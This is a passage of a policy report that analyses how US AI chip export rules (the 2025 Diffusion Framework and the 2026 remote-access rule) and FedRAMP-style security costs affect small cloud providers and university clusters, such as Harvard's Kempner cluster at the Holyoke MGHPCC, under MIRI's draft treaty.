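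Buyers without approval had to apply for a license if they wanted more chips than the exemption allowed. BIS would normally have granted licenses until the country's quota ran out, and refused them afterwards. A government could double its country's quota by making security commitments to the United States. Purchases under the exemption did not count against the quota, but the quota gave small firms little protection. Patel and colleagues point out that one cloud company could use up a whole country's share by building a cluster of 20,000 GB200 chips, an investment of around $1 billion. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed warned clients in *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) that companies without approval were now racing every other importer in their country.

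### Universal and national approval

BIS called an approved operator a "validated end user", and the framework created universal and national versions of the status. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS wanted to account for data centers where different companies own the building, guard it, own the chips and use them.

Universal status was open only to companies based in top-tier countries. With one approval, such a company could build data centers anywhere except embargoed countries, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new location. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing capacity in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its capacity in the United States.

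Companies from the middle tier could also get national status, but it covered one country at a time. The ceiling rose each quarter, from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027, more than six times the quota for an entire country.

The conditions published by BIS were largely the same for both:

- Every data center had to meet the controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security approval for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this each year.
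- The server rooms could have no windows. Each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system on its perimeter with a 15-minute response time.
- The company had to vet staff, guard against insiders, secure chips in transit and detect tampering.
- Twice a year it had to give BIS an account of its chips, facility by facility. BIS could audit its records and sites and withdraw its approval.
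- It had to remove certain Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain and disclose ties with Chinese companies.

Much of this compliance cost, especially for the guards and the yearly assessment, is fixed. The cost of counting chips and checking them for tampering grows with the fleet, but it is probably smaller. BIS allowed newcomers with no track record to qualify with a "credible plan" to meet the security standards. Most of the security conditions would have applied only from January 2026, a year after publication.

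The approval process would also have favored established American and allied companies. An existing committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed applications, according to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program*. BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, while applicants for national status might have had to wait for their own government to reach an arrangement with Washington. CSIS expected large cloud providers from top-tier countries, including specialist AI clouds, to find many of the requirements routine because they already had the necessary security staff and monitoring systems. Companies elsewhere often used cheaper Chinese networking equipment, which they would have had to replace.

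A company with national status also had to send BIS a list of its current customers twice a year and name potential customers in its application, while a company with universal status had to do neither. A Malaysian cloud company would thus have disclosed its customers to the US government, while an American rival in the same city could have kept its list private.

The framework was also stricter on tenants than MIRI's draft would be. Under MIRI's draft, an owner too small to run a monitored site could keep its chips by housing them at someone else's. The Diffusion Framework required approval for both the chips' owner and any other company that operated them, so a small cloud could not rely on its host's approval. The building's landlord did not need approval, but might have had to sign certifications covering its own responsibilities, such as the guards. The framework would therefore have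 affected who owned chips as well as who operated them. Small owners that couldn't get approval could only buy within the exemption, compete for the quota or rent.

### The capture claim

Patel and colleagues concluded that the framework "was effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. The accusation is both that these companies would gain from the framework and that they got the government to write it that way. A company can gain from a rule it never asked for, so the two claims have to be considered separately.

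The evidence on the rule's effects is fairly good but narrower than the word "capture" implies. Patel and colleagues say that the rule would favor the three companies over foreign providers and over AI clouds from middle-tier countries, but not that it would hurt all smaller clouds. They expected most of the largest specialist AI clouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and G42, to carry on as before by growing in the top tier and getting licenses for the middle one. G42 is from the United Arab Emirates, a middle-tier country, so the divide between American and foreign companies was not absolute.

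Larger companies could still get more chips under universal status, because the ceiling was a percentage of what a company already owned. The table applies the 7% limit to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and to a hypothetical small cloud provider, with results in H100-equivalents.

| Operator | Capacity owned | Most it could place in one middle-tier country |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5,000,000 | about 350,000 |
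| CoreWeave | about 852,000 | about 60,000 |
| Hypothetical small cloud | 20,000 | 1,400 |

Universal status limited the chips a company could install in a single country to a percentage of the chips it owned. Under that limit, a small cloud company could have gone through a four-agency review and still been allowed fewer chips in a country than an unapproved buyer could import in a year, while Google could have installed seven times the quota for an entire country. National status was better for most companies because its ceiling, 100,000 at the time, was the same for applicants of any size. Universal status allowed more than that in a single country only to companies with over 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and only hyperscalers owned that many. A small operator with national status could, on paper, have caught up with a large one, whereas percentage limits would have kept companies with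 universal status in roughly the order they started in.

The limits also hardly constrained the three companies said to have captured the regulator. Patel and colleagues' data showed that all the major US hyperscalers would keep well over half their capacity in the United States for years, and over three-quarters in the top tier. But CSIS estimated that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the 7% limit, which was a tighter constraint on a company with a smaller base at home. The framework would therefore also have favored the hyperscalers with the most chips in America over the others.

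Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data-center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, with nearly half of it built for Nvidia's most advanced chips. Developers borrow to build data centers and need paying tenants quickly. CSIS predicted that a local developer waiting for national status would lease its halls to an American hyperscaler with universal status instead of leaving them empty. The developer would have kept the building, while the hyperscaler would have owned the chips, run the machines and chosen the customers. This closely resembles the last two steps of the argument that consolidation would concentrate the market, except that the local developer is held back by a delay in approval instead of a compliance cost.

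The 7% limit would have restrained this at first. The five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 7% of that is about 1 million. At roughly one kilowatt each, these would draw about 1 gigawatt, less than the 1.7 gigawatts of AI capacity that Malaysia was planning. Some data halls would have stayed empty or gone to less demanding work. But the hyperscalers' fleets have been growing so fast that the limit might have risen above the planned capacity before the buildings were finished.

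CSIS expected much of the displaced demand to move to allied countries, above all Australia. Colocation companies have about 75% of the Australian market, and the three largest mainly build for hyperscale clouds. The largest may prefer a few very large customers, which makes it less likely that colocation companies would take in the small owners displaced by a consolidation rule.

The effect on the world market would have been smaller than on Malaysia. According to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS, more than three-quarters of AI data-center capacity was in top-tier countries, where top-tier companies faced no limits. CSIS's forecasts also deserve some caution. It thought the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the framework, but the administration abandoned it within four months.

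### What the companies said

Oracle publicly attacked the framework three times between December 2024 and February 2025. In the January post, Glueck argued that FedRAMP High was designed to protect sensitive government data, and that thousands of commercial data centers didn't meet it and had no reason to. Applying it to them, he wrote, would "fundamentally change the economics of data center deployment". Oracle had been through the process, which he described as "not for the faint of heart". Glueck was fighting the rule and had an incentive to exaggerate the burden, but if a company as large as Oracle found approval hard, a cloud provider with fifty employees would probably find it harder.

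Glueck also wrote in his post that the rule's supporters in government were presenting it as protection for US hyperscalers against global competition. If he reported them accurately, the advantage for large American companies was deliberate, which bears directly on the capture claim. He rejected the protection, writing that "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way." Oracle would have been among the companies the rule supposedly protected, but it stood to lose more in Malaysia than it would gain from weaker foreign competitors.

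Glueck also raised practical questions that any consolidation rule would have to answer, such as whether it would cover a bank that runs cloud equipment in its own data center, or machines in a building that another company manages. He wanted the government to regulate only the very large sites, which draw so much power that nobody can hide them, whereas MIRI's draft would burden small sites most.

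Google also objected, saying in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI policy that the export rules put disproportionate burdens on US cloud providers. This is some evidence against the idea that Google obtained the rule for its own benefit, but does not refute it, because a rule that costs a company money can still give it an advantage over rivals if it costs them more.

In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the new administration to remove the framework's quantity limits for middle-tier countries but keep its security standards. The quantity limits held back Microsoft's foreign competitors more directly than any other part of the framework, so a company that had captured the regulator would hardly have asked to lift them. Keeping the security standards would have suited Microsoft, which could easily afford to meet them. But both requests are also consistent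 with the simpler explanation that Microsoft wanted to sell as much as possible abroad.

All these complaints came from very large companies, so the likely effect on a cloud with a few thousand chips has to be inferred from the text of the rule. The charge that the framework favored the biggest American companies holds up reasonably well for middle-tier countries. The charge that those companies captured the regulator is much weaker, because their public statements are evidence against it and the rule fits its stated purpose. A government worried about smuggling would want a few large, easily audited operators abroad regardless of what Microsoft wanted.

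### From approved operators to checks on customers

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's client note, reports that BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the requirements due on May 15, 2025, and promised a replacement. The framework remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. A draft replacement with three tiers appeared in March 2026 but never took effect.

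Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips rented them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as data centers there sold computing power to customers in China. It was unclear whether US law allowed these rentals, but BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden them since 2023.

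The replacement rule that BIS issued in November 2026 covers rented computing power and took effect on November 19. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which is unusual for an export control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know that it provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under the arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. If an H100 earns about $14,000 a year in rent, the threshold corresponds to roughly $11 million in annual sales.

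In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale notes that 12 million is less than half the old license-free amount and expects more companies to reach it. The comparison is a little misleading because the old limit covered all the chips a buyer imported, while the new one covers only the computing power the buyer provides to customers from the restricted countries. A cloud provider with 50,000 chips and no such customers uses none of the new limit, although it has to be able to prove that.

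According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control the customers. If a data center can't or won't supply the information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule still applies after delivery, so a data center needs a license if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold with chips it has had for years, even if another company imported them.

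The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. US-based companies and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a detailed report every month.

The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Framework's country tiers, its exemption for small buyers and its approved status for data centers. The United States therefore no longer has a list of vetted data-center operators with easier access to chips. It regulates whom operators serve, and in five countries it treats American companies differently from others.

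### Large firms or American ones

Suppose four companies each want to install 10,000 H100s in Malaysia. The table compares how the 2025 framework would have treated them, had it applied, with how the 2026 rule treats them, assuming none serves Chinese customers.

| Company | 2025 framework | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| US hyperscaler | universal status | no license, monthly reports from its supplier |
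| US cloud with 30,000 chips | universal status would allow only 2,100; for more, national status or a license from the quota | no license, monthly reports from its supplier |
| Japanese cloud with 200,000 chips | universal status | license, decided case by case |
| Malaysian company | national status, or a license from the quota | license, decided case by case |

The framework favored large companies from a group of allied countries, while the 2026 rule favors American companies of any size, at least in these five countries. The small US cloud does much better than before, and the Japanese one does worse. Small foreign buyers are also worse off. Under the framework, for example, a university in Thailand or Brazil could have imported up to 1,699 H100s a year without a license. It now needs a license because BIS abolished the exemption without replacing it.

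In practice the two kinds of favoritism overlap, since the world's largest clouds are American. A landlord in Johor, Malaysia, where developers have built many of the new data centers, can still fill a building quickly by leasing it to Amazon or Microsoft. But it could also lease to a small American cloud, which would get chips just as easily. If the 2026 rule concentrates the market in these countries, it will probably do so by driving out local and allied competitors, while small American ones could survive.

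The restriction on serving Chinese customers, by contrast, applies to all operators. WilmerHale notes that it has no exception for data centers run by US companies. It may be harder on large operators in one respect, because BIS adds up the computing power supplied from "linked data centers", sites that share work and resources as a single system. A hyperscaler with many connected sites could therefore cross the threshold when an operator with separate buildings would not. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with many sites consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

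The cost of checking customers isn't proportional to the number of chips an operator has. A hyperscaler may have millions of accounts to screen, but it already has the software and lawyers to do it. A small AI cloud might have ten large customers, and one employee could investigate their ownership in a few weeks. The burden is heaviest for a small cloud with many small customers, which has to build a screening system with little revenue to pay for it.

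Operators that built their business on Chinese demand have the most at stake, whatever their size. CSIS reported in 2025 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, and that the data-center company DayOne was adding 415 megawatts, much of it for ByteDance. Some of this business might survive because the rule exempts data centers that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show users, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. For the rest, DayOne and similar companies need either a license or new tenants.

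The rule also changes the relationship between hosts and tenants, which would matter for any consolidation rule. WilmerHale says that the license requirement reaches anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data-center operator that took no part in importing it. Exporters may also have to consider whether an acceptable customer is training or supplying models for a Chinese one. An operator in that position will want to know who its tenants' customers are, and it has good reason to turn away tenants that are merely hard to check. The US government sets the limits on access, but operators apply them first, and cautious operators will refuse more tenants than the law requires. A rejected tenant can try another host when there are dozens, but it might not find one if a consolidation rule had left only three, all with the same legal advice.

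It is too early to see the rule's effects on the market. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027. WilmerHale doubts that the agency has legal authority for all of the rule, because Congress has considered but not passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license.

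## FedRAMP: what a security approval costs a small cloud provider

The Diffusion Framework borrowed its main security standard from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which has vetted cloud services for US government use since 2011. Companies of very different sizes have gone through the process, and a few have told auditors what they spent.

FedRAMP binds federal agencies, not cloud providers. A provider that finds approval too expensive gives up only its federal customers, whereas under a consolidation rule it would have to stop running its own data center. Small firms that skip FedRAMP therefore don't show up as closures, and those that apply presumably expect the approval to pay for itself.

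### How a service gets approved

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the process in *Cloud Security* (2024). For most providers it had four parts:

1. The provider works out whether a breach of its service could do low, moderate or high damage, puts in the security controls for that level, and documents them in a security plan.
2. An accredited private assessor, which the provider chooses and pays, tests the controls. The provider then writes a plan for fixing whatever the assessor found.
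3. A federal agency that wants the service acts as sponsor. It reviews the file, accepts the remaining risk and authorizes the service. After a final check by the FedRAMP office, other agencies can reuse the work.
4. The provider keeps looking for weaknesses and reporting them, and the assessor returns periodically.

Four of the 13 providers that GAO surveyed, two of them small businesses, had trouble finding an agency to sponsor them. Agencies wanted the services but did not want to pay for the first authorization, which they estimated at $12,000 to $706,000 per service. Providers could also apply to a joint board of three agencies, but the board chose applicants partly by how widely the government already used their services, which did not help newcomers.

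### What approval costs and how long it takes

Eight of GAO's 13 providers gave cost estimates for 2020 to 2022. These ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million, an average of $1.55 million. All eight included the assessor's fee, but four left out their own staff and contractors. One provider's estimate of about $367,000 covered only the assessor. A small business reported $3 million for staff, contractors, the assessor and new infrastructure. This is only one firm, and GAO says its sample can't be generalized, but it suggests that approval can be expensive for small providers too.

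Other estimates are similar. FedScoop's older article *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized* gives a median cost of $2.25 million for four providers that owned their infrastructure, with a range from just under $500,000 to just over $4 million. *FedRAMP opens the door to charging CSPs*, a blog post by Coalfire, which sells these assessments, cites an average cost of $2 million.

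No official figures exist for the cost since then. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making companies report what they pay assessors, but it dropped the proposal a month later. According to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), companies objected that the prices were private and not comparable, and some commenters warned that firms might falsify them. So nobody can say how much money the program's recent reforms have saved.

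Some of these costs would not carry over to a chip consolidation rule. Eight providers in GAO's sample, including all three small ones, found it slow and expensive to rework services they had built for commercial customers, and four ran duplicate security tools in a separate government version. Such a rule would cover an operator's whole fleet, so operators would not need a second version. But it would bring yearly costs for guards, cameras and inspectors' visits, while GAO's figures are mostly one-time costs of getting approved.

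The process was also slow. In a review of its own record, FedRAMP (2025) says that the whole process took new services two to three years, if they could find a sponsor at all. The final government review alone often took more than a year. The office then assigned nearly all its staff to the backlog, and by September 2025 it had cut that review to under 30 days. A company's own preparation takes additional time.

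Delay can cost more than compliance. At the rental price used below, an operator earns about $16.8 million a year from renting out 1,000 H100s. If the chips sat idle during a 30-day review, it would lose $1.4 million, and a year's wait would cost more than five times the yearly compliance bill assumed below.

### Who gets through

FedRAMP has evidently not shut small firms out. It had approved 300 services by April 2023, and its online marketplace listed 557 by late November 2026. The best official figure for small firms, from FedRAMP (2018), is old and puts them at over 30% of its cloud providers. More recently, Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026) called federal cloud spending with small businesses "a bright spot" in the market.

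However, most of these companies sell software. GAO counted 1,478 cases in which a major agency authorized a FedRAMP service, and 65% were for software alone. Only 17% involved any rented infrastructure. A software firm can avoid much of the work by running its product on Amazon's or Google's machines, which already have approval. A small AI cloud that owns its chips would have to secure the machines and the building too, so the 30% figure probably overstates its chances.

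FedRAMP may be more patient with very large providers. Dudley and Burke (2026) report in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, a ProPublica investigation, that in 2024 federal reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" for one of Microsoft's biggest cloud products. The reviewers could not vouch for its security, but FedRAMP approved it anyway. This one case can't prove that a small company with the same documentation would have failed, but it fits the concern that regulators find it hard to act against an operator that many customers depend on.

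### Did the 20x reform bring in smaller providers?

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new process called 20x. Instead of long written descriptions, providers supply automated, regularly updated evidence that their security works, and they no longer need a sponsor. The first pilot drew 26 applications in under three months, more than the joint board had handled in its last four years (FedRAMP, 2025).

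FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* credits removing the sponsor requirement with letting in many of these services. The largest group of applicants made compliance software for other companies. They were unusually well prepared for the test, so their success is a poor guide to how an ordinary small cloud provider would do. The new process also took a lot of work from the providers' engineers, so some of the cost may have moved from paperwork to engineering.

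FedRAMP opened the second pilot only to firms that had passed the first, to AI products it had prioritized, and to a few other services it considered critical. FedRAMP (2026) counted 14 qualifying applications. The final rules came out in June 2026 and require more than the pilots did, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*.

The rules replaced the old levels with four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP (2026) says that a provider can now increase its investment as agencies' interest grows. This could spare a small firm from having to spend millions before its first sale.

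The results so far are modest, with 37 services approved under 20x by late November 2026. The marketplace has grown by about 200 services since October 2024, so more than four-fifths of the growth came through the older process, mainly because the government worked through its backlog faster. In fiscal 2025 FedRAMP approved 131 services through the older process and 13 under 20x. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) gives the previous year's total as 49.

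FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* lists OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and the camera company Flock Safety among the holders of 20x approvals, and reports that nearly 100 products have begun the process. FedRAMP publishes no breakdown by company size, so it is unclear whether the rest come from small firms. The marketplace's list of additions over 30 days in November has 72 names. Many are obscure, but the list includes none of the specialist AI clouds CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda.

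By early November 2026, FedRAMP had also granted no 20x approvals at Class D, the strictest level, which the Diffusion Framework would have required of validated end users. Its 2025 plan was to begin testing that level with hyperscale infrastructure. Dropping the sponsor requirement clearly increased the number of applicants, but there is no evidence yet that 20x has made approval affordable for a small company that runs its own machines.

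### The cost per chip-hour

A fixed cost matters to a cloud company mainly through what it adds to the price of an hour on one chip:

added cost per chip-hour = yearly fixed cost ÷ (chips × 8,760 × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the year's 8,760 hours in which a customer is paying for the chip. The table uses assumed values of 70% for utilization and $3 million a year for fixed cost.

The $3 million is an assumption. It matches what the small business GAO described spent, but that firm spent it once. For comparison, two guard posts staffed around the clock at $40 an hour would cost about $700,000 a year, not counting cameras, audits or security staff.

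EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an index price of $9.52 for the newer B200 in late November.

| Chips | Added cost per chip-hour | Compared with H100 rent of $2.74 | Compared with B200 rent of $9.52 |
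|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $30.58 | 11 times | 3 times |
| 100 | $4.89 | 179% | 51% |
| 1,000 | $0.49 | 18% | 5% |
| 10,000 | $0.05 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | $0.0005 | 0.02% | 0.005% |

The cost of FedRAMP approval would put a cloud with 100 H100s out of business but barely affect one with 10,000. The rule would therefore determine whether clouds with 1,000 to 10,000 chips survive. MIRI's draft also doesn't specify whether clusters in that range could stay where they are. To keep the cost below 5% of revenue, an operator would need about 3,600 H100s or 1,000 B200s, so small clouds with the newest chips could bear it much more easily than those with old ones.

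The result is proportional to the assumed cost. At $300,000 a year, the bottom of GAO's range, 360 H100s would be enough to stay under 5%. If the $3 million were a one-off payment spread over five years, with no further costs, an operator with 1,000 chips would face about 10 cents an hour instead of 49. At 50% utilization, the 49 cents would rise to 68.

A small cloud might try to pass the cost on, but its largest competitors would have almost no extra cost to recover and so no reason to raise their prices too. The 1,000-chip operator would have to charge $3.23 for an H100 that others rent out at $2.74. Some customers might pay that for better service or a local data center. Otherwise the cost comes out of profit, and 18% of revenue could easily be the entire profit of a company that borrowed to buy its chips.

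Rising GPU rents make the cost of approval easier to cover. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents rose 35% for H100s and 120% for B200s between January and October 2026.

Contract prices for AI chips may not keep rising. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising for large, well-networked ones. Musk was trying to rent chips at the time and gave no figures. If he is right, prices are weakest for small operators, which have the highest compliance cost per chip.

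If the rental price of a B300, about $10.85 an hour, fell by 10%, an operator would lose more than a dollar per chip-hour. That is over twice what the rule would cost an operator with 1,000 chips, so an ordinary downturn could hurt small clouds more than the rule would. But a downturn would also hurt their larger rivals, while the rule's fixed cost would barely affect them.

### Changing who pays, and for what

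So far the $3 million has been a cost per company. The next table changes that, still at 70% utilization.

| Version of the rule | 100 chips | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1 million chips | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million per company | $4.89 | $0.49 | $0.05 | $0.0005 | the largest companies |
| $3 million per site, at most 20,000 chips each | $4.89 | $0.49 | $0.05 | $0.02 | owners of large, full sites |
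| $300 per chip | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 | smaller clouds |
| $3 million per company, government pays $367,000 | $4.29 | $0.43 | $0.04 | $0.0004 | small clouds, slightly |
| Space in an approved building with 50,000 chips, at cost | $0.50 | $0.06 | $0.01 | not needed | tenants or hosts |

The per-site version is probably the most realistic for a consolidation rule, because guards and cameras protect individual buildings. A company with a million chips in 50 sites would pay $150 million a year instead of $3 million, the same cost per chip as a specialist cloud with 20,000 chips in one building. Large sites would then have the advantage, whoever owns them. A company with 10,000 chips spread over ten cities would pay ten times as much per chip as one with the same number in one place. It would have a strong reason to close nine of its sites, which inspectors also want.

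The $300 per chip represents the cost of seals or tracking devices. An operator with 10,000 chips would still pay $3 million, but one with a million would pay $300 million. All operators could raise prices by the same 5 cents an hour, and customers would pay most of the cost. This version protects small clouds from large ones, but it burdens old chips more than new ones because old chips earn less.

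A government subsidy for the inspection alone would cover only a small part of the $3 million. The one provider in GAO's sample that reported the assessor's fee on its own paid about $367,000, or an eighth of that total. Paying the fee would save a 1,000-chip operator 6 cents per chip-hour and leave it with 43 cents. Covering the full $3 million would solve that operator's problem but make little sense for the smallest sites. A cluster of 100 H100s brings in about $1.7 million a year in rent, so the government would spend more to secure the cluster than it earns in a year. Buying the chips or paying to move them would be cheaper.

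Publicly funded inspections could also create a queue. FedRAMP began fiscal 2025 with nearly 90 services waiting and a plan to approve 50. It began the next year with nearly ten full-time jobs unfilled during a federal hiring freeze, and a government shutdown then stopped its meetings with providers for six weeks. Those at the front of such a queue benefit from it. Under 20x, FedRAMP gave priority to a list of AI products, including ChatGPT. MIRI's draft would put the largest sites first.

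For most small clouds, the cheapest option is to rent space in a building that someone else has already had approved. A host with 50,000 chips would spend about 1 cent per chip-hour on compliance. The table also includes $300,000 a year for work the tenant must still do itself, such as vetting its own staff, so compliance remains expensive for a tenant with 100 chips, at 50 cents per chip-hour.

ExecutiveBiz's *stackArmor Gains FedRAMP High Authorization for The Armory* describes a FedRAMP-approved environment where software companies can run their products and reuse its security controls. This lets small firms skip much of the approval process, but the environment runs on Google Cloud, so Google gains a customer each time a firm joins.

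A chip rule could work the same way if it let tenants rely on their host's approval, which the Diffusion Framework did not. The tenant's savings would then depend on the host's price. For a cloud with 1,000 chips, a fair share of the host's compliance cost is about $60,000 a year, while securing its own building would cost $3 million. If only one approved host had room, it could add nearly $2.7 million to the rent before the tenant would save money by securing its own building. If the law barred the tenant from staying in its own building, that limit on the rent would not apply.

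## Universities and companies whose own clusters would have to move

At the costs assumed for a FedRAMP-style approval, an owner with a few hundred chips could not afford to secure a building for them. It would have to move the chips to someone else's building, or sell them and rent computing power. Universities and ordinary companies own many of these small clusters. How much they would lose depends largely on who runs the building they move to. A group of universities in New England already shares a building that no cloud company controls.

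### Counting the Kempner Institute's chips

The Kempner Institute, a Harvard center for research on natural and artificial intelligence, runs one of the largest university AI clusters. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John 2026) describes an expansion to 1,144 chips of four kinds. MIRI's draft treaty would move clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents. Kempner's cluster is just above that threshold by a simple count of chips, but two of the four kinds are much slower than an H100, so it may be below the threshold in H100-equivalents.

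The draft defines an H100-equivalent by speed, as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its test for whether a cluster is covered also includes memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The table converts Kempner's chips to H100-equivalents by speed and by memory.

| Chip | Number | Speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents by speed | Memory per chip | H100-equivalents by memory |
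|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 144 | 312 | 45 | 40 GB | 72 |
| H100 | 384 | 989 | 384 | 80 GB | 384 |
| H200 | 424 | 989 | 424 | 141 GB | 747 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 192 | 504 | 98 | 96 GB | 230 |
| Total | 1,144 | | about 950 | | about 1,430 |

The A100s are an older version with little memory, according to the Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* page. The RTX PRO 6000's speed comes from NVIDIA's figures for the desktop version. The server version is about 5% slower, which would lower the total by only five units.

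The institute's own figure is 1.79 exaFLOPS (1.79 quintillion operations per second), nearly twice the speed in the table. This is probably because the institute mostly uses the doubled speeds that chip makers quote for calculations where the chip can skip zeros. An H100 reaches about 1.98 petaFLOPS on that basis, so the institute's figure equals 905 H100-equivalents.

Kempner's cluster is just under the 1,000 line when measured by speed but well over it when measured by memory. That line appears only in an appendix by Scher and colleagues, which uses the speed-based unit and doesn't mention memory, so the likelier reading is that the cluster would have to move. Seven more eight-chip H200 servers would put it over the line, so an owner in this position could escape the duty by buying more chips.

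### A shared building in Holyoke

Kempner's cluster is already off campus, in the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center (MGHPCC), a data center in Holyoke, 90 miles west of Boston. Under the draft's definition of a cluster, other institutions' chips in the building would count too. MIT's *New research computing services available* reports that MIT installed 308 GPUs there over one summer, and a new statewide machine will add hundreds of B200s. The building as a whole is almost certainly above 1,000 H100-equivalents.

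The Holyoke data center (MGHPCC) very probably holds fewer than 10,000 AI chips. A spokesperson told The Shoestring (2026), a local news outlet, that the center's power use was "well below 15" megawatts, and ordinary processors and storage use part of that. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, few buildings of this kind could hold 10,000 AI chips. The draft does not specify whether clusters of this size stay or move. Inspectors would gain little from moving these chips, because the building is already secure. MIT CSAIL's *Holyoke Data Center (MGHPCC)* describes 24-hour security and strictly controlled access, with ID cards for only a few people from each university. The center would have more trouble meeting the draft's preference for keeping AI chips apart from ordinary computers, because the building mixes them.

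A nonprofit company runs the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center (MGHPCC). Its members are Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, the University of Massachusetts and Yale, according to MGHPCC's *Governance*. A former president of Boston University chairs the board, Northeastern's chief financial officer is the treasurer, and most of the other directors run research or computing at the member universities. A separate group works with the center's staff on security, space, power, budgets and cost sharing.

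The building cost almost $95 million, according to Boston University's *Open for Computing*. The five founding universities, the state and several companies paid for it, and construction took two years. The new AI machine has a similar mix of funders. MGHPCC (2025) reports a $31 million state grant, which the six universities will match, and expects total funding to exceed $120 million by 2030. At least 40% of the machine's time will go to startups, nonprofits and colleges that are not members, according to the Massachusetts AI Hub's *Artificial Intelligence Compute Resources*.

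The Holyoke data center consolidates computing without a hyperscaler. Harvard still owns the Kempner Institute's chips, Harvard staff manage the cluster, and the institute decides who may use it. If every university in the region housed its machines there, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated by building would be 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. But the nonprofit that runs the center has no shareholders to profit from higher prices, and it could overcharge its largest tenants only if they voted for it.

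Smaller tenants have less protection. In 2021 the University of Rhode Island became the Massachusetts Green HPC Center's first academic partner from outside Massachusetts (*URI partners with the Massachusetts Green HPC Center*, 2021), and Worcester Polytechnic Institute moved its cluster to the center in 2025. Neither university is one of the center's six members or has a director on its board. They presumably pay fair prices, but they depend on their contracts and the members' goodwill.

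WPI's move also suggests how long relocation takes. WPI's *Massachusetts Green High Performance Computer Center Facility* explains that demand from research and AI had used up its capacity, and that moving would save on campus electricity and construction. MGHPCC reported on May 5, 2025, that WPI was joining, and on August 28 that the work was complete. Those dates are 115 days apart, just within the 120 days that Article V of MIRI's draft allows. But the second notice mentions "many months of hard work", so planning must have begun well before May. WPI also had a willing host with free space, which many owners would lack if they all had to move in the same four months.

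Other regions could build shared centers like Holyoke's, but not quickly, and Holyoke itself may not be able to add another. NEPM's *Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium* (2026) reports that the city council banned all future data centers in June 2026 and exempted the existing one. The ban followed a proposal for a 20-megawatt commercial data center in a vacant mill. The exemption names only the universities' center, and The Shoestring found it unclear how the ban would affect a separate supercomputer that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory runs in the city. A treaty that required new shared buildings would have to overcome this kind of local opposition.

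### Other university clusters

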